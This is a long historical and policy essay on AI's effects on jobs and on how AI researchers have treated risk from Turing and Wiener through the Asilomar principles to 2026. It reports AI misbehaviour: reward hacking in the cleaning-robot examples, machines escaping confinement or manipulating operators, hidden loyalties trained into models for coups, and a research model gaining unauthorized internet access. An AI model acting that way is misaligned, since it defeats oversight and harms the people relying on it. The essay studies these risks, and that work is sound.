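Productivity, meaning output per hour of work, was 2.4% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, while hourly pay and benefits rose only 0.7% after inflation. Productivity has grown by 2.3% a year since late 2019, clearly faster than the 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019, but only about equal to the 2.2% average since 1947. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low* that Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, said the gains so far predated AI. Productivity grew at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third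 quarter alone, but that figure was revised up from 3.6%, and a single quarter is too short to show a trend.

Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, said in November 2026 that AI had displaced relatively few workers so far and had created some new occupations, but he warned of possible "serious short-term disruptions". IANS's *US* (2026) reports that he thought how the benefits were shared would depend partly on competition, workers' bargaining power and whether AI replaced people or helped them.

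### Does the researchers' target decide who loses?

Automation has clearly reduced the incomes of taxi drivers, clerks and factory workers, and young people in jobs exposed to it may be next. There is much weaker evidence that AI researchers determine the amount of harm by choosing to match human performance.

In the payroll study, young people's employment fell mainly in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, and was flat or rising where they use it to complement their own work. This supports Brynjolfsson less than it first seems to, because the study compares ways of using AI, often with the same general-purpose models. One company may use a model to answer customers and another may use it to advise staff, but the researchers who built it had the same target in both cases. The difference in employment must therefore come largely from the jobs and from employers' decisions.

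One of Brynjolfsson's own studies, of a software-support call centre, supports a similar point. A program suggested replies like those the best human agents would give, so it was human-like in his terms, but agents could ignore the suggestions. New and less skilled agents became much more productive, while the best agents gained little or nothing. The study doesn't settle what happens to jobs, because an employer with more productive beginners might hire fewer of them. A better test would give similar firms either a tool designed to do the work or an equally capable one designed to advise, then track hiring and pay for several years.

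The goal of matching humans would matter much more if researchers fully achieved it. The model of Agrawal and colleagues gives a hopeful result only if people still do a second task, such as driving the car once the app has found the route. A system that outperformed people at most economically valuable work, as OpenAI's Charter proposes, could do many of those second tasks too, and driverless taxis already do the driving. In 2018 Brynjolfsson and two colleagues examined 950 occupations and found none in which machine learning could do every task, but that was before any model in the payroll data existed.

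## Which risks did AI researchers see before 2000?

The fear that people will lose power to machines, or to whoever owns them, is about as old as electronic computing. From the late 1940s, some of the researchers who made AI possible described how this could happen. Colleagues read several of these warnings and sometimes answered them, but hardly anyone changed their research as a result.

### Turing's forecast of 1951

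In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC discussion programme, Turing (1951) asked what would follow if thinking machines were possible. He thought they would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", since they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. He concluded that people should expect the machines "to take control" at some stage.

His other BBC talk that year, *Can Digital Computers Think?*, was more cautious. He said that even if people kept the machines subservient, perhaps by switching off the power at the right moments, they would feel humbled as a species. He compared this to the possibility that pigs or rats might one day overtake us, which nobody worries about because it would take millions of years. He thought the danger from machines was closer, "remote but not astronomically remote", and that if it came at all, it would almost certainly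 come within the next thousand years.

*AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early ideas about AI risk, treats the first talk as a serious argument that machines could go quickly from thinking to taking over. *Alan Turing and evil Artificial Intelligence*, an Oxford University Press blog post, reads Turing as making fun of such fears. It points out that he called the prospect "remote" and referred to *Erewhon*, Samuel Butler's satirical novel about a country that destroys its machines.

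Turing was certainly joking in places, but the blog post leaves out the rest of his phrase and his remark that the danger "is certainly something which can give us anxiety". It also connects his reference to Butler with his remark about pigs and rats, although they come from different talks. Turing probably thought a takeover was a real possibility within decades to centuries and saw no need to do anything about it yet. He suggested no precautions. The blog post also says there was no reason to doubt his 1952 estimate that a computer would need at least 100 years to pass his test, but language models passed a version of it in 2025.

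### Wiener and Samuel

Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, worried about who would control the new machines. In *Cybernetics* (1948), in a passage reposted by Radical Notes as *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics*, he wrote that he and his colleagues could only hand their science over to "the world of Belsen and Hiroshima". He thought that refusing to develop it would just leave the work to less responsible engineers. He had "a very slight hope" that a better understanding of people and society would outweigh what the science added to the concentration of power. He refused further military work himself and tried to warn trade unions about automation.

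Wiener (1949) warned about machine autonomy in *The Machine Age*, an essay for the *New York Times*. He wrote that every degree of independence given to a learning machine was "a degree of possible defiance of our wishes" (quoted in Vice). The newspaper asked him to rewrite the essay and then never printed it, so it had almost no readers until a scholar found the draft in MIT's archives in 2012.

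Wiener's full argument appeared in *Science* in May 1960. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, reasoned roughly as follows:

1. A machine that learns can outdo its designer. The best example was a checkers program that adjusted how much weight it gave to each feature of a position, and after 10 to 20 hours of play could beat the man who wrote it.
2. The designer then no longer understands many of the steps by which the machine reaches its decisions. People may work them out eventually, but perhaps long after the machine has finished its task.
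3. Stopping a machine takes information as well as an off switch. Wiener compared this to a nervous disorder, ataxia, in which patients have sound muscles but can't stand because they can't feel the position of their limbs. Someone watching a very fast machine may not know until too late that it needs stopping.
4. If people can't correct the machine in time, they must be sure they have given it the purpose they really want, and not "a colorful imitation of it".

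His most serious example was a machine that learns when to launch nuclear weapons. It couldn't learn from real nuclear wars, so it would have to practise on war games. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win by those rules while sacrificing the nation's survival. This could happen even if the machine were no more intelligent than people in general.

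Arthur Samuel of IBM, who wrote the checkers program, published a refutation in *Science* that September. In the extracts in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel*, he insisted that a machine "is not a genie" and has no will. He argued that its apparent intentions are those of its programmer, or "subsidiary intentions" that it derives from these by rules the programmer has specified. He wrote that believing otherwise meant either believing in magic or regarding the human will as an illusion.

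Samuel was right that the people who build and use a machine remain responsible for it, but Wiener's argument did not depend on the machine having a will. He retold the story of the monkey's paw, in which a father wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death. Such magic is dangerous because it grants exactly what people ask for. Samuel's "subsidiary intentions" also allow for this problem, since a program told to win may derive steps toward that goal that nobody wanted. His own program had shown that a programmer can write the rules for learning without knowing what the machine will learn.

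Wiener's argument had weaknesses too. In another of his examples, a factory programmed for maximum output bankrupts its owner, who learns too late that he should have stopped making bottles six months earlier. The owner had enough time to notice the overproduction, so the problem is his carelessness, not the machine's speed. A checkers program that surprises its author does no harm, because it controls only its moves. Wiener's danger arises only when people give a machine a badly chosen goal, the power to do something irreversible and too little supervision. In those cases, his argument was the stronger one in the exchange.

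Samuel never changed his mind about Wiener's fears. In comments drafted for the mathematician P. R. Masani, Samuel (1981) described Wiener's later concern with automation as an "almost paranoid obsession" and said his fears had proved largely unjustified. According to Samuel, Wiener had been calm about computers in 1952 because he expected them to remain severely limited. Samuel agreed that computers had since overcome many of those limits but thought the calm was still justified.

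### Good's intelligence explosion

The statistician I. J. Good had worked with Turing on codebreaking during the war. In a 1959 passage that Muehlhauser quotes, he wrote that a good enough machine could design an even better one, and that an "explosion" of rapid improvement would then clearly occur. He thought the result could be a utopia or the extermination of the human race, and that it was important to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings".

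His better-known paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design its own successors. It would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

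Whether an explosion happens depends on how fast the design work gets harder. Suppose a machine takes a year to design a successor that works twice as fast. If the next design is no harder, it takes six months, the one after that takes three months, and any number of generations would fit into two years. If each design is twice as hard as the last, every generation takes a year and progress is steady. Good did not show which case was more likely.

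The condition that the machine be docile is also close to circular. People would depend on the machine to explain how to control it, but they could trust the explanation only if they already controlled it. Good saw part of the difficulty in 1970, when he warned that switching off the power might not work because the machine could recommend its own operators, have them paid well and later replace them with robots. He wanted an association to study the subject and hoped people would discuss the safeguards thoroughly by 1980.

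In *Scientific American* in 1966, Marvin Minsky predicted "a rapid evolutionary process" once programs could truly improve themselves. He left open whether people could keep "some sort of control of the machines, assuming that we would want to". The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge argued in 1993 that confining such machines would be impractical. If a confined machine thought a million times faster than its guards, a week for them would give it about 19,000 years to think of a way out.

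### Lake Como, Weizenbaum and McCarthy

Insiders other than Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT professor who wrote Eliza, also criticised AI, although histories of the field often present him as the only one. *The 'artificial intelligentsia' and its discontents* (Powell, 2023) documents this with archive records of a meeting at Lake Como in June 1972, four years before Weizenbaum's famous book. Donald Michie, who led AI research at Edinburgh, persuaded the Rockefeller Foundation to host the meeting. The ten participants included John McCarthy, although an earlier history had reported that he refused to come.

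They listed dangers that sound familiar today:

- People might lose freedom by handing decisions to machines, or lose control because nobody understood complex systems.
- Automatic systems that ran cities might disregard human values.
- The technology might help "political megalomaniacs", or allow a "democratic tyranny" based on surveillance and persuasion.
- Countries might compete ruthlessly to develop it.

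The group also discussed remedies, such as government monitoring of access to large databases and research on programs that could understand other programs. But in the statement they all signed, they recommended no action and said that machine intelligence needed more time to develop. McCarthy considered it "too early to speculate", although in his planned speech he predicted that AI would help people understand the consequences of different policies much better.

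Powell calls it disingenuous to claim that it was too early to act on AI's dangers, and blames threats to funding as well as the researchers' own hopes for AI. The evidence about funding is suggestive but circumstantial. Michie's early plans covered only the threats from AI. By the time the group met, he knew that the Lighthill Report would criticise his work, and the agenda had grown to include benefits. The charge of disingenuousness also seems harsh for some participants, since a person can sincerely list possible dangers and still think it too soon to act on them.

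Nearly all the participants were Michie's fellow AI researchers. The director of the villa thought the group badly needed anthropologists, political scientists and philosophers. Michie also left out the historian Lewis Mumford, whose 1964 essay on authoritarian technology linked autonomy to concentration. Hong explains in *Man and Machine in the 1960s* (2004) that Mumford thought the greatest weakness of centralised systems had been their dependence on people who could resist or disobey, and that automation removed that dependence. This link is more direct than the one in *How AI Fails Us*, because it concerns what rulers and owners can do once they no longer need anyone's cooperation.

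In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum argued that people should not give computers certain tasks even if computers could do them, whereas Turing, Wiener and Good had asked what might happen if machines became very capable. He was disturbed that psychiatrists had taken Eliza as a step towards automatic therapy. He distinguished calculation, which follows rules, from judgement, which draws on having lived as a human being. He thought a computer should not replace a person in any role that depends on respect, understanding or love. He also opposed research with irreversible side effects that nobody could fully foresee. His main example was speech recognition, which he thought would make mass surveillance easier.

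Weizenbaum reported that McCarthy had once asked what judges know that people cannot tell a computer, and had answered that they know nothing of the kind. Weizenbaum found even the question obscene. McCarthy defended his answer in a hostile review, *An Unreasonable Book*, which called Weizenbaum's book moralistic and incoherent. He thought using a program as a therapist would be moral if it cured people, though nobody yet knew how to write one that would. He also warned that fierce and vague moral condemnation invites abuse by authorities.

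McCarthy had found a weakness in Weizenbaum's argument, which gave no clear test for which tasks should be off limits to computers and sometimes weakened its own principle. When Weizenbaum wrote that "we ought not now to give computers tasks that demand wisdom", his reason was that nobody knew how to make computers wise, which is a claim about what they can do. But McCarthy's answer assumes that only results matter. A defendant may reasonably want a judge who can be held responsible for the sentence, even if a program would have passed the same one.

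Weizenbaum was less isolated in this view than the usual account suggests. In 1971 the psychologist Richard Gregory, Michie's former colleague, had discussed a machine judge and argued that measuring outcomes could not settle such questions, because they were moral. Michie used Gregory's paper to win support for the Lake Como meeting and put one of Weizenbaum's papers on the reading list. Even so, when Weizenbaum's book appeared in 1976, Michie accused him of "demagogy". ARPA's speech-recognition programme ended the same year because its results had disappointed the agency, not because of the book.

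### The campaign against Strategic Computing

In 1981 researchers at Xerox PARC began an email discussion about computers and nuclear war. It grew into Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR), whose early members included Terry Winograd. Severo Ornstein, a CPSR founder who had helped build the ARPANET, published a critique of DARPA's Strategic Computing programme in 1984 with two PARC researchers, Brian Cantwell Smith and Lucy Suchman.

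Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR) argued that DARPA was promoting AI as a way to deal with the confusion of battle, even though AI handled confusion badly. Like any other computer system, an AI system could act inappropriately in a situation its designers had not foreseen, so CPSR opposed letting such systems make decisions where a mistake could be catastrophic. It worried more about this kind of failure than about the danger Wiener had imagined, of a machine pursuing the wrong purpose too well.

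In its 1983 plan, DARPA argued mainly that modern weapons would leave people too little time to decide. Its director, Robert Cooper, went further at a 1984 Senate hearing on missile defence, suggesting that technology might stop a president from making a mistake.

The argument soon moved to the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan to shoot down Soviet missiles. David Parnas resigned from an advisory panel on its software in 1985 because he believed nobody could make the software trustworthy without testing it in a real attack. That October, he and Weizenbaum debated two of the panel's remaining members, Danny Cohen and Charles Seitz, at MIT. The panel proposed dividing the system into loosely connected parts so that one fault would not disable everything. This was a serious engineering answer, but it did not solve the problem of testing or address CPSR's broader objection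 to relying on computers for such decisions.

### Why did so little change?

| Warning | What it concerned | Who answered | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1951 | Competition with humans and autonomy | Critics who denied that machines could think | No research existed to redirect |
| Wiener, 1948 to 1960 | Concentration, then autonomy | Samuel | Wiener gave up military work |
| Good, 1959 to 1970 | Competition with humans and autonomy | Few people, and Minsky largely agreed | No clear effect |
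| Lake Como group, 1972 | All three | The group itself, which advised waiting | Michie tried and failed to continue the work |
| Weizenbaum, 1976 | Autonomy, especially in judging and caring for people | McCarthy and Michie | No clear effect on research or funding |
| CPSR, 1984 | Autonomy in weapons | DARPA | Critics organised, but the programme continued |

Researchers had heard of the risks long before 2000. As early as October 1964, *Fortune* published *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964), which discussed fears that machines would take people's jobs or even end civilisation. Burck himself worried that computers would tempt people to give up important decisions, including moral ones, according to *Researchers in 1964 were already warning about the risks of AI* (Kahn, 2024).

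A common explanation for the inaction is that the machines were too weak to worry about, which fits Good's warning well, since no program of the 1960s could design a better computer. It doesn't fit CPSR's warning, because a weak machine is more dangerous than a strong one if people trust it with weapons. It also fits poorly with how researchers talked about benefits. McCarthy, for example, predicted what AI would do for government policy while saying it was too early to discuss the harm.

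Military funding explains some of the silence in the United States, where DARPA paid for most AI research and critics risked offending the main funder. But Michie was worried about civilian funding in Britain, and Samuel worked for IBM, which had its own reasons to reassure customers. Samuel still held the same views in 1981, long after he had left IBM for Stanford, so IBM's interests can't fully explain them. Weizenbaum criticised military research while at MIT, one of the largest recipients of military research funding, and kept his post.

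Professional loyalty seems to have affected what researchers did more than what they said. Minsky, Good and Michie all discussed the dangers openly, and CPSR's founders belonged to the same small community as the people they criticised. Lynn Conway, for example, helped plan Strategic Computing at DARPA after coming from PARC. But Michie defended the field when Weizenbaum attacked it in public, and he invited friends and colleagues to a meeting that might have gone differently with outsiders.

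Some researchers also believed that holding back would achieve nothing. Wiener wrote in 1948 that less scrupulous people would take over the work. Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that intelligent machines "threaten our existence", but he thought humanity had "very little choice" about building them, because it would need them to survive other disasters such as an asteroid or a deadly virus. Neither belief rules out research on making the machines safer, which Good had called for.

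After the Lake Como meeting, Michie asked for only £4,000, or about $10,000 at the time, to spend two years studying the social implications of AI with the same group. A fellow participant told him that the others showed little support for the idea. He then tried to arrange further conferences in Greece in 1974, 1975 and 1976, but each time could not find enough money or enough people willing to come.

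## When did risk become part of AI research itself?

Forty years after Michie's failed attempts, the founders of DeepMind helped organise a conference on the effects of AI, and researchers could win grants to study its dangers. Risk had become a subject within AI research, but this had much less effect on what the rest of the field tried to build.

### The panel of 2008 and 2009

Eric Horvitz of Microsoft commissioned a one-year study of AI's long-term effects while he was president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society. *More on the AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009) lists 25 panel members, including Sebastian Thrun, who had led Stanford's team in the desert race. The panel met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists had discussed the dangers of genetic engineering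 in 1975.

Horvitz and Selman (2009) reported in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* that the panel doubted there would be an intelligence explosion of the kind I. J. Good had described, or that people would lose control of intelligent systems on a large scale. Some members wanted a clearer definition of an intelligence explosion, so researchers could work out how likely one was. The panel also wanted more research on how to understand and verify what complex systems might do.

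Its other proposals concerned nearer-term problems. It recommended work on machines that complement people and hand control back to them smoothly, which is close to what Licklider wanted in 1960. It also discussed who should pay when an autonomous system causes unexpected harm, and warned of malicious software that could learn about its victims, though as far as the panel knew, nobody had built any yet.

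Horvitz and Selman stressed that their situation was very different from that of the biologists, who had met during a moratorium on some of their own experiments. AI researchers in 2009 openly called their progress disappointing, and it was reasonable for them to see no emergency three years before AlexNet. But the panel also suggested telling the public that radical outcomes were unlikely. That was premature, because some of its members thought the technical work needed to judge this still had to be done.

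The panel had one lasting product. Horvitz (2014), in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, traces that long-running Stanford project back to it.

### Puerto Rico and the 2015 letter

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, held a private meeting in Puerto Rico. The institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists an organising committee that includes DeepMind's three founders, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and both chairs of the AAAI panel.

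Bart Selman, one of those chairs, explained there why opinions had changed. He recalled that in 2009 the warnings had come from outside AI and had seemed alarmist. By 2015, many researchers thought progress was speeding up. The main reason he gave in his slides, *Intelligence Explosion*, was that machines were finally starting to see and hear. He also pointed to the unexpected success of neural networks once they had enough computing power and data, and to unprecedented commercial interest in the field. The developments that concentrated compute therefore also helped persuade researchers to take risk seriously.

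Selman saw no agreement about what to do. He thought researchers might support a ban on lethal autonomous drones, but that restricting the underlying techniques would be much harder because they also had peaceful uses. He considered adding safeguards to AI systems more promising.

The open letter that came out of the meeting took this approach. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, as published in *AI Magazine*, recommends more research to ensure that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". It doesn't call for slowing down or choosing a different goal. More than 8,000 people signed it.

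Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, listed the research that the letter had in mind. They began with jobs and inequality, then turned to law and ethics, and divided the technical work into four questions:

- Verification: does the system meet its formal requirements?
- Validity: are those the right requirements?
- Security: can outsiders manipulate it?
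- Control: can people correct it once it is running?

A robot vacuum cleaner shows why the first two differ. If its designers reward it for collecting as much dirt as possible, it can dump its container on the floor and clean up the same dirt repeatedly. A proof that it maximises the dirt collected would be correct but useless. Norbert Wiener had worried about the same kind of mistake in 1960.

Russell and colleagues also argued that people could support this work without believing that superhuman AI was likely. Its possibility was enough to justify a small research budget, just as the possibility of a fire is enough to justify buying home insurance.

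Elon Musk promised $10 million to the Future of Life Institute. The institute chose 37 teams from nearly 300 applicants and planned to give them about $7 million from Musk and the foundation Open Philanthropy, according to Kumar (2015), in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*. Some teams would teach machines to infer people's preferences, and others would study weapons or the economy. Five months after the grants, Musk and others founded OpenAI, also citing AI's risks, with pledges of $1 billion. Concern about AI therefore helped finance both safety research and a new competitor in the race to build AGI.

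### Accidents as an engineering problem

When *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) appeared, many machine-learning researchers still thought of AI risk as speculation about superintelligence. The paper set those scenarios aside and defined an accident as unintended harmful behaviour that results from poor design. It used an imaginary cleaning robot to describe five kinds of problem.

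| Problem | What the robot might do |
|---|---|
| Side effects | Knock over a vase because that is the quickest route |
| Reward hacking | Switch off its camera so that it sees no mess |
| Scalable oversight | Throw away a phone because it can't ask about every object |
| Safe exploration | Try putting a wet mop in an electrical socket |
| Distributional shift | Apply habits learned in an office to a factory, where they are dangerous |

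The vase shows why such problems are hard. A designer could penalise the robot for breaking it, but nobody can list everything a robot should leave alone. A more general idea is to penalise change:

score = task reward − λ × d(s, s₀)

Here *s₀* is the state of the room at the start, *s* is its state now, *d* measures the difference between them, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose the robot gets 10 points for moving a box and loses 1 for taking the longer route around the vase. Without a penalty, it smashes the vase, because 10 is more than 9. If the penalty for a broken vase is 3 points, it goes around, because 9 is more than 7. But if a person then moves a chair, the room differs from its starting state, and the robot can improve its score by putting the chair back.

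Amodei and colleagues therefore considered comparing the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing. But "doing nothing" is hard to define for a robot halfway through carrying a heavy box. They had no complete solution, but they had turned a vague worry into something researchers could test and score. This suited a field that already judged its work by measured tasks.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) gave growing autonomy as one of three reasons to expect safety problems to increase, along with more complex agents and the spread of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. It argued that a system that only gives recommendations can do relatively little harm, while one that controls machinery may do harm that people can't correct in time. The paper treated greater autonomy as a trend to prepare for and didn't discuss whether researchers should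 resist it, though no small group of researchers could have stopped it. Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, who co-wrote it, later co-founded Anthropic, which has produced some of the best-known safety research and also builds very capable autonomous systems.

### The Asilomar principles

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute held another conference, this time at Asilomar, where the AAAI panel had met. Participants commented on a draft list of principles, rewrote it in small groups and then voted. At least 90% of participants supported each of the 23 principles in the final list, according to the institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017).

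Such broad agreement was possible partly because the wording was so open-ended. The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) says people should choose "how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems", which would allow almost any amount of autonomy. Two other principles come close to addressing concentration, though neither provides a way to check compliance. Under one, whoever controls highly advanced AI should respect the civic processes on which society depends. Under the other, superintelligence should benefit all of humanity "rather than one state or organization".

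The computer scientist Bill Hibbard argued in *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means* that unless developers disclose what their systems are for and how they work, the public has to trust "technology elites" to interpret the principles fairly. Dan Weld of the University of Washington, who signed the principles, thought that talk of superintelligence distracted from job losses and terrorists using AI, which worried him more.

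### What do research papers reveal about priorities?

Researchers' papers might be better evidence of their priorities than the letters they sign, since signing a letter takes only a minute. In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2022) studied 100 of the most cited papers from two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, half from 2008 and 2009 and half from 2018 and 2019. Six researchers read the abstracts, introductions, discussions and conclusions, and labelled more than 3,500 sentences with the qualities each presented as desirable.

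| What they looked for | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Performance presented as a merit | 96% |
| Efficiency presented as a merit | 84% |
| A reasoned link to a need of society | 15% |
| A mention of possible harm, without discussion | 1% |
| A discussion of possible harm | 1% |

The 15% consists of 11% that gave some justification for the link and 4% that gave a rigorous one. Another 17% named a social need without explaining the link, and 68% named none.

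Over the decade, the share of papers with at least one corporate author rose from 24% to 55%, and the share with any corporate tie, including funding, rose from 45% to 79%.

Birhane and colleagues argue that even technical-sounding values favour whoever already has resources. Their best example is efficiency. Few of the papers that praised efficiency valued using little computing power or data, and none gave evidence that it would help people with small budgets. Authors usually used the word to mean that a method could scale up to larger models or more data. This is consistent with the history of scaling laws, in which better methods gave the largest savings to developers with the most chips.

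It is harder to infer what a whole field values from such papers. A highly cited paper on a faster way to solve equations, for example, may have no foreseeable use worth discussing, and the study doesn't compare its papers with those in mathematics or physics, which might look much the same. Conference papers are also short, and authors write them to please reviewers. Birhane and colleagues agree that authors write for reviewers, and give this as a reason for choosing the papers, because they show what authors think the community rewards. They also acknowledge that they chose influential papers instead of a random sample. They agreed with each other only moderately on which values a paper contained, but more on social needs and harms.

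A later rule change supports the objection about reviewers. In 2020 NeurIPS required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, good and bad. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) examined all 1,898 accepted papers and found that about 90% had attempted a statement. Only 2% of papers in the earlier sample had mentioned possible harm. The samples differ, and not every 2020 statement discussed harm, but researchers can't have acquired new values in a year, so most of the change must come from the rule.

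Many of the statements were thin. The statements averaged 169 words, and ranged from just "Not applicable" to 4,337 words in OpenAI's GPT-3 paper. They used more positive terms than negative ones. Researchers opted out in a quarter of papers on theory.

NeurIPS dropped the separate statement after one year and replaced it with a checklist. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021) explained in *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* that the organisers wanted to give authors more guidance and flexibility. Authors could answer "no" when asked about negative impacts without risking rejection for it. Any discussion of harm now had to fit within the page limit, which the organisers raised by one page. Jessica Hullman (2024) noted in *A suggestion on how to improve the broader impacts statement requirement* that ICML later introduced its own requirement and offered a ready-made sentence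 to authors who felt they had no particular impact to highlight.

The NeurIPS question is still asked. *What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You* (2026), a study of benchmarks, answers that it has "no obvious or inherent / direct links to potential harms". That may well be true, but the answer is so easy to write that it is little evidence of how hard anyone looked for harms.

A newer count comes closer to what researchers do. Reviewers at ICLR, another leading conference, can flag a paper on ethical grounds, and the conference publishes its reviews even when it rejects the paper. Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, found 446 flagged papers that authors had withdrawn or had rejected and then released again in a new version. They compared the two versions of each:

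- In 217 cases, the authors had changed nothing related to the concern.
- In 153, they had mainly changed how they described the work.
- In 76, or 17%, they had changed methods or procedures, for example by removing personal identifiers or adding a safety test.

Authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped those concessions after a rejection. One author told Nishi and colleagues that peer review was "really about an editorial process".

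The 83% without a substantive change does not measure misconduct, because usually only one of the three to five reviewers had raised the concern, and that reviewer may have been wrong. The study also leaves out projects that authors abandoned because of a flag. Still, it suggests that review changes what researchers write more than what they build. If so, a paper's wording is poor evidence of its authors' priorities.

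### How much research is about safety?

The best overall estimate is that about 2% of AI research from 2017 to 2022 was related to safety. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a project at Georgetown University, published this estimate in 2024. It used software to identify papers related to safety in a broad sense, so work on keeping control of very capable systems must be a smaller share.

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, found a much higher share in a narrower group. Of 9,439 papers on generative AI published by five companies and six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025, they counted 1,178, or about 12%, on safety and reliability. Their definition covers making models follow people's intentions and testing them, as well as bias and other problems that appear once the public uses a system. They found that the companies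 increasingly concentrated on testing models and making them follow people's intentions.

These figures are compatible, because most AI papers come from outside those 11 institutions and many concern narrow applications with little need for safety research. Both figures leave out work that companies keep secret, and neither measures money or compute. On compute, OpenAI's broken promise may be more informative than any count of papers. In July 2023 the company said it would devote 20% of the compute it had secured to controlling superintelligent AI over four years. It dissolved the team responsible in May 2024, and *Fortune* reported that the team had never received close to that share.

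### Why concentration of power came later

Safety researchers gave the three emphases unequal attention.

| Document | Competition with humans | Autonomy | Concentration |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAAI interim report, 2009 | Doubts about an intelligence explosion | Verification, human control and liability | Not discussed |
| Research priorities, 2015 | Jobs, and machines that surpass people | Most of the technical agenda | Unequal incomes |
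| *Concrete Problems*, 2016 | Superintelligence set aside | A main reason for the work | Missing from its list of related problems |
| Asilomar principles, 2017 | Careful planning for advanced AI | Human values and control | Two general principles |

Autonomy probably received the most technical work because it was the easiest to study. A researcher can put a simulated robot in a room with a vase and count how often it breaks the vase, but there is no comparable experiment for a company that becomes too powerful. Company funding may also have mattered, since a laboratory gains more from making its product reliable than from studying its own power. Critics such as Siddarth and colleagues wrote about concentration, but they worked mostly apart from the researchers who studied accidents.

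Two papers from 2025 brought the subjects together. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that people could lose control of society without any machine seizing it. Economies and governments serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does those jobs more cheaply, a company or country that keeps using people falls behind its rivals, so each has a reason to switch even if all would prefer that nobody did. Institutions then have less reason to look after people. The losses also reinforce each other, because a company that no longer needs workers can use its wealth to influence laws that might have protected workers. The paper extends Brynjolfsson's argument about bargaining power from wages to politics and culture.

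*AI-Enabled Coups*, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines deliberate seizures of power. Anyone attempting a coup has needed soldiers and officials who could refuse to help, but AI could make their help unnecessary. A head of state could replace them with systems that openly obey only him. Someone at an AI company could train a hidden loyalty into a model that the army later adopts. Or a small group could keep the strongest systems to itself and use them to plan, hack and design weapons. The researchers propose that independent auditors look for hidden loyalties, that military AI refuse illegal orders, and that no small group have sole access to the most powerful systems.

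Lewis Mumford had made the central point in 1964, when he wrote that automation frees rulers from depending on people who might disobey. The new papers add detail about how this could happen and, for coups, specific precautions. They also suggest that once autonomous machines exist, whoever holds the compute needs far fewer people's cooperation. This is a different link between autonomy and concentration from the one in *How AI Fails Us*, and the wish for autonomous machines may have done little to concentrate compute.

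Both arguments are forecasts, and both assume AI that can replace most of the people institutions depend on. The danger from exclusive access also depends on how far ahead the leader is. Open-weight models a few months behind would limit that danger, unless progress became so fast that a lead of a few months was decisive.

### From statements to a pause

Public statements after 2020 made stronger demands. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter drew more than 31,000 signatures, but the leading companies did not pause. That May the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. Their signatures showed that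 they no longer dismissed the danger, but the statement did not commit them to any action.

The October 2025 statement on superintelligence called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that developers can do it safely and strong public support for going ahead. It challenged the aim of surpassing people, which earlier documents had either accepted or not addressed while asking for precautions. More than 106,000 people have signed the statement, but the three laboratory heads did not.

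Risk interrupted a major programme in September 2026. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days after a research model gained limited access to the internet, as the company described in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). It had announced a two-week pause in some of its training the month before. When frontier training resumed, the models no longer had live internet access.

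These pauses are better evidence of changed priorities than a signature, because a company that delays loses ground to its rivals. They also show that a leading laboratory can stop on its own, which sceptics of the 2023 letter had doubted. But the September pause was a response to a particular failure, and it ended once OpenAI had changed its safeguards. The company's first goal was still to build an automated AI researcher, and it released a new flagship model, GPT-6.2 Astra, about six weeks later. It would be stronger evidence if a laboratory gave up a profitable capability because it had found no way to make it safe, or moved a large share of its compute to safety research for years.

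The biologists of 1975 also resumed their experiments, but only after scientists from many institutions had met to agree on conditions, whereas OpenAI alone decided when to stop and when it was safe to start again.

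## How do current rules treat human competition, autonomy and compute?

No American law gave anyone outside OpenAI a say in when the company could resume training. Legislators have mostly asked the largest developers to describe their precautions and report accidents, and have used the field's own measures to decide which developers and models to cover. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the laws of California, New York and Illinois, which all cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Congress has passed no general rules for private AI systems.

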